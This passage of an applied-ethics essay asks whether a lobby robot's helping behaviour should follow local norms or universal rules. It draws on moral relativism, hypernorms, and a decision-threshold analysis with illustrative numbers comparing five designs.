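Most people in Lima may want a robot to pick up their papers, but that doesn't settle whether local norms should decide what the robot does. Moral relativism seems to support the engineer, but the term covers several claims. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines meta-ethical relativism as the view that there is no single true or most justified morality. Normative relativism is the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people who have a different morality. Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies disagree deeply about morality.

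The 1990 study of India and the United States gives descriptive relativism only partial support, since the two groups agreed about saving a life.

A meta-ethical relativist could say that "he ought to have picked up the papers" is true relative to Indian standards and false relative to American ones, but this doesn't settle whose standards apply to a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two answers. Appraiser relativists, the more common kind, use the standards of whoever makes the judgement, so an engineer in California could judge a robot in Chennai by Californian standards. Agent relativists use the standards of whoever performs the act, but a robot has no community of its own. The norms of the city where the robot stands don't automatically apply under either view.

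The philosopher Gilbert Harman offers another version. He argues that "you ought to do this" applies only to people who have a motivating reason to do it, and that such reasons usually come from an implicit agreement with others. People in Lima may have such an agreement about dropped papers, but a tourist who has just arrived hasn't joined it.

Most philosophers think relativism doesn't imply tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats tolerance as a separate claim about how people should act. A rule that everyone must respect local norms would itself be universal.

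Universalists hold that some moral judgements are true everywhere, but they don't have to favour a uniform default. "Give people small help when they want it" could be a universal duty, and it would still lead a robot to help one man and leave another alone. The robot's behaviour should depend on whether local approval makes an act right or is only evidence of what the recipient wants. If it is only evidence, a man's refusal should outweigh the opinion of the whole city. If approval makes help right, his refusal counts only where the local norm lets it count, which seems a good reason to treat approval as evidence.

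*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) repeats the common criticism that relativism offers no way to decide between conflicting moral systems. This is a practical problem in a lobby where visitors come from several communities. Universalists look for agreement instead, and are more likely to find it about saving lives than about picking up dropped papers.

### Universal norms with room for local ones

In the 1990s, the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed a compromise for companies that work abroad. In *Values in Tension*, Donaldson (1996) argues that managers should neither follow every local custom nor apply their home standards everywhere. He considers some acts wrong anywhere, but thinks practices such as gift giving in Japan can follow local custom.

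In their full theory, Donaldson and Dunfee imagine a contract that all rational people would accept. The contract contains "hypernorms", principles by which people can judge all other norms. Within those limits, real communities such as professions, companies and countries have "moral free space" to make their own rules. Scherer (2015) explains in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?* that hypernorms keep the theory from becoming relativism.

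Donaldson and Dunfee list 11 kinds of evidence that a principle is a hypernorm, including widespread agreement, the laws of many countries and the teachings of major religions. This is how their scheme might apply to helping:

| Possible norm | Some of the evidence | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help when a stranger's life is in danger | Several countries require it by law, and Indians and Americans both see a moral duty, but most US states have no general legal duty | Probably a hypernorm |
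| Pick up a stranger's papers | Indians tend to see a duty and Americans a choice | Moral free space |
| Refuse to help people of a particular caste | It conflicts with international standards against discrimination | Unacceptable anywhere |

Scherer doubts that identifying hypernorms is this easy. He asks why there are 11 kinds of evidence rather than 10 or 12, and how to weigh them when religious teachings conflict with industry standards. He also warns that powerful groups shape many of the institutions on the list. In his view, people need to justify norms by arguing about them under fair rules. For a lobby robot, that would mean consulting the people who use the building, including those the majority would rather not help.

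The theory also requires communities to give their members a voice and a right to leave. Those conditions are hard to meet in a public building. A man who has to renew his passport there can't easily go elsewhere, and probably nobody consulted him about the robot.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar structure for AI. Language, formality and other conventions could vary freely, and substantive advice could vary where reasonable people disagree, as they do about individualism and collectivism. Competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would be required everywhere. OpenAI's localization policy also combines fixed principles with an adjustable style.

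Under Kazeev and Phan's scheme, how readily a robot picks up papers could probably vary by place. But their fixed requirements don't clearly ensure that it would call an ambulance for the man on the floor. A robot can be lawful without calling where there is no legal duty to rescue. They judge competence by whether an AI achieves its user's goals, and the man may not be the user. A robot maker who adopted their scheme should therefore add the emergency call as a fixed rule.

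Critics could object that any fixed rule comes from a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence does too, but reply that their requirements can be tested externally, for example by checking whether a statement is true. This reply only partly works for rescue. Researchers can test whether an early call for help saves lives, but only moral argument can show that people owe a stranger that call. People in very different societies do seem to accept this duty.

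### What a community accepts

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give communities a larger role. They define norms by patterns of approval and disapproval among strangers. By this definition, people in the lobby have a norm of picking up papers if they generally frown at anyone who steps over the papers, even if few people help.

Leibo and colleagues argue against a single standard for every setting because an AI built to please everyone may please nobody. In their example, one language model runs both a comedy-writing app and a technical-support app. Jokes are appropriate in the first because the user chose to open it. The man in the lobby didn't choose to use the robot, so the building's owner can't claim that the man accepted its behavior by walking in.

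They would also divide control among individuals, communities, companies and governments. A visitor could tell the robot to stop, the building's managers could decide how readily it offers help, and the government could require it to make emergency calls. Country would then be only one of many factors that matter. For example, a hospital and a nightclub in the same city could need more different defaults than two hospitals on different continents.

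Leibo and colleagues don't claim that whatever a community accepts is good, and they point out that slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women do more than their share of necessary but unrewarding tasks, partly because others ask them more often. If a robot learned from people's reactions whom to ask for help with the papers, it might choose a woman every time without anyone objecting.

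### People whom the local norm fails

A robot that copies common behaviour can also copy common failures to help. If it had learned from the bank customers in Essen, it would have driven around the dying man. Supporters of local defaults can reply that they treat behaviour only as evidence of what people want. But the customers' behaviour was no evidence of what the man on the floor wanted. If the aim is to learn what people want, that is a reason to survey recipients instead of watching helpers.

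A default based on place can also serve migrants, visitors and minorities poorly. In an invented city, 90% of people are locals and 10% are migrants. If 75% of the locals and 25% of the migrants want help with dropped papers, the city average is 70%. A robot that helps everyone unasked would then give unwanted help to a quarter of the locals and three-quarters of the migrants.

Local defaults could misjudge migrants, but a uniform worldwide default could misjudge even more people. With separate defaults for locals and migrants, the robot would have to guess who is a migrant from appearance or accent. It would be better to let everyone refuse help easily before the robot touches anything.

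Some local norms also exclude people from help. Kazeev and Phan cite support for caste segregation in housing or marriage in India as an example of a view that hundreds of millions of people hold. If a similar norm discouraged people from touching a low-caste stranger, a robot that followed it might leave him on the floor. Donaldson and Dunfee's scheme would rule this out, as would a policy that lets location affect how the robot helps but not whom it helps.

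It can be hard to tell whether a local norm reflects the wishes of the person who needs help. Suppose a woman falls and bystanders tell a robot not to touch her because it has a male voice. If she says she would rather wait for a woman, the robot should respect that. If only the bystanders object, they are restricting her access to help. If she can't speak, the robot can call an ambulance without touching her.

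Finally, if everyone's life matters equally, a robot shouldn't be slower to call an ambulance in Oslo than in Lima. Supporters of local defaults can accept this and, in emergencies, change only the phone number and the language, which leaves people with the same chance of rescue. The objection is much weaker when a robot could help someone pick up dropped papers, because nobody has a right to equal help with that, and some people would rather not have it.

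### How sure the robot needs to be

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, sets out a rule for how a machine should act when it isn't sure that someone wants help. Horvitz used the rule in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings.

For the robot, let *p* be the chance that the man wants unasked help. Let *B* be how much he benefits from it if he does, and *C* how much it costs him if he doesn't. Doing nothing scores zero. Helping has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the robot should help when:

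*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The following values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

| Situation | Benefit if wanted (*B*) | Cost if unwanted (*C*) | Help if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man collapses | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Man drops his papers | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Man drops his papers while rushing to a meeting | 6 | 3 | 33% |

Suppose 70% of people want unasked help in locale A and 50% in locale B. Both figures are far above the threshold for a collapse, so the robot should call for help in both places. Even if an unwanted call left the man 50 points worse off because of a large ambulance bill, the threshold would be only 33%.

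For dropped papers, the robot should help in country A but not in country B. The expected score for helping is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 in A and 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 in B. But if the man is rushing, the robot should help in both countries, so whether he is rushing can matter more than which country he is in.

The result also depends on how much people mind unwanted help. If wanted help has a benefit of 2, the robot should act differently in the two locales only when the harm of unwanted help is at least 2 and less than about 4.7. Below that range it should help in both locales, and above it in neither. A survey that measures only whether people want help therefore isn't enough to set a default.

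A robot may need to hold back more where people are more helpful, which is the opposite of copying the local helping rate. Patel and Chernova measure a robot's value by comparing what happens with what would have happened without the robot. Suppose bystanders in one town would help 80% of the people who want help with their papers, and leave everyone else alone. The robot's help then adds only 20% of the usual benefit, or 0.4 points, and the threshold rises to 88%. If bystanders would help only 40% of those people, the threshold is 71%.

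A small clue from the man can make the locale irrelevant. Suppose 80% of people who want help look at the robot, as do 20% of people who don't want it. If he looks, the chance that he wants help rises to 90% in A and 80% in B, so the robot should help in both. If he doesn't look, it falls to 37% in A and 20% in B, so the robot should hold back in both.

### Asking first

Horvitz's rule also allows a machine to ask the user. LookOut did nothing when the user probably didn't want help, acted when the user probably did, and asked when the probability fell in between. Users could set the two thresholds that separated these cases.

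Suppose that having to answer the robot's question takes half a point off the score, whether or not the man wants help. Asking then has an expected score of 2 × *p* − 0.5. For dropped papers, asking scores better than helping unasked or doing nothing whenever *p* is between 25% and 83%. Since *p* is within that range in both locales, the robot should ask in both, with an expected score of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B.

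This depends on the question being only a minor nuisance. If the nuisance exceeded 1 point, the robot should go back to helping unasked in A and doing nothing in B. It may well be significant, since American office workers found an unasked offer from AI about as threatening as a finished draft. It could also differ between places, and researchers would need to measure that to be sure that asking suits everywhere.

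The robot can at least make unwanted offers less intrusive. Under *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that interact with people, a robot should offer help only when there are signs of need, and ask a brief question if the situation is unclear. If there is too little evidence to approach, it should stay available without interrupting. If the person declines, it should stop and not repeat the offer. One of San Martin's participants wanted a robot to stand still at first and show a light when it was talking to him. Nine of the 20 participants worried about help that came too promptly.

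### Five designs for the lobby

The same invented numbers allow a rough comparison of five designs. The scores are averages for dropped papers, with half of the visitors in locale A and half in B:

| Design | What the robot does about dropped papers | Average score | Main risk when someone collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Picks them up everywhere | 0 | The single setting is too cautious for emergencies |
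| By locale | Picks them up in A and does nothing in B | 0.25 | It applies B's setting to emergencies too |
| By individual | Picks them up if the man looks at it | 0.72 | An unconscious man gives no signal |
| Ask first | Asks everywhere | 0.70 | It waits for an answer that never comes |
| Fixed core with local variation | Asks everywhere, in the local manner | About 0.70 | Its makers leave the emergency call out of the core |

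A robot that knew every visitor's wishes would score 1.2. Varying the default by place achieves only about a fifth of that, even though the example assumes that the two places differ by 20 points and that this difference is known exactly.

The uniform design scores zero here because its gains in A cancel its losses in B, the same score it would get if it never picked up papers. Its advantage is that outsiders can easily check whether it treats people in both places alike.

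Adapting to the individual works well if the person's signals are reliable. A robot in someone's home could update its estimate over time, as the CARESSES software did with people's habits, but to do the same, a lobby robot would have to recognise returning visitors, perhaps by their faces. Past refusals can also mislead a robot, because someone who has repeatedly turned down help with his papers may still want an ambulance.

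Asking first works almost as well and doesn't require the robot to store anything about him. For this to be safe, the robot needs a rule for what to do when he doesn't answer. It should leave his papers alone if he doesn't answer a question about them, but call for help if he has collapsed and doesn't respond.

A fixed core with local variation is the best of the five because it treats emergencies and minor help differently. In every locale, the robot would call for help in an emergency, respect refusals and serve everyone. It would normally ask before giving minor help, and the locale would affect its wording, how near it stands and how it interprets gestures. If good local surveys showed that nearly everyone in a city wanted help with dropped papers, it could help with them there without asking.

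Someone still has to decide which rules belong in the fixed core. Kazeev and Phan recommend publishing those rules with reasons and letting affected communities challenge them. In the lobby, the building's managers could post the robot's rules by the entrance and give visitors a way to object.
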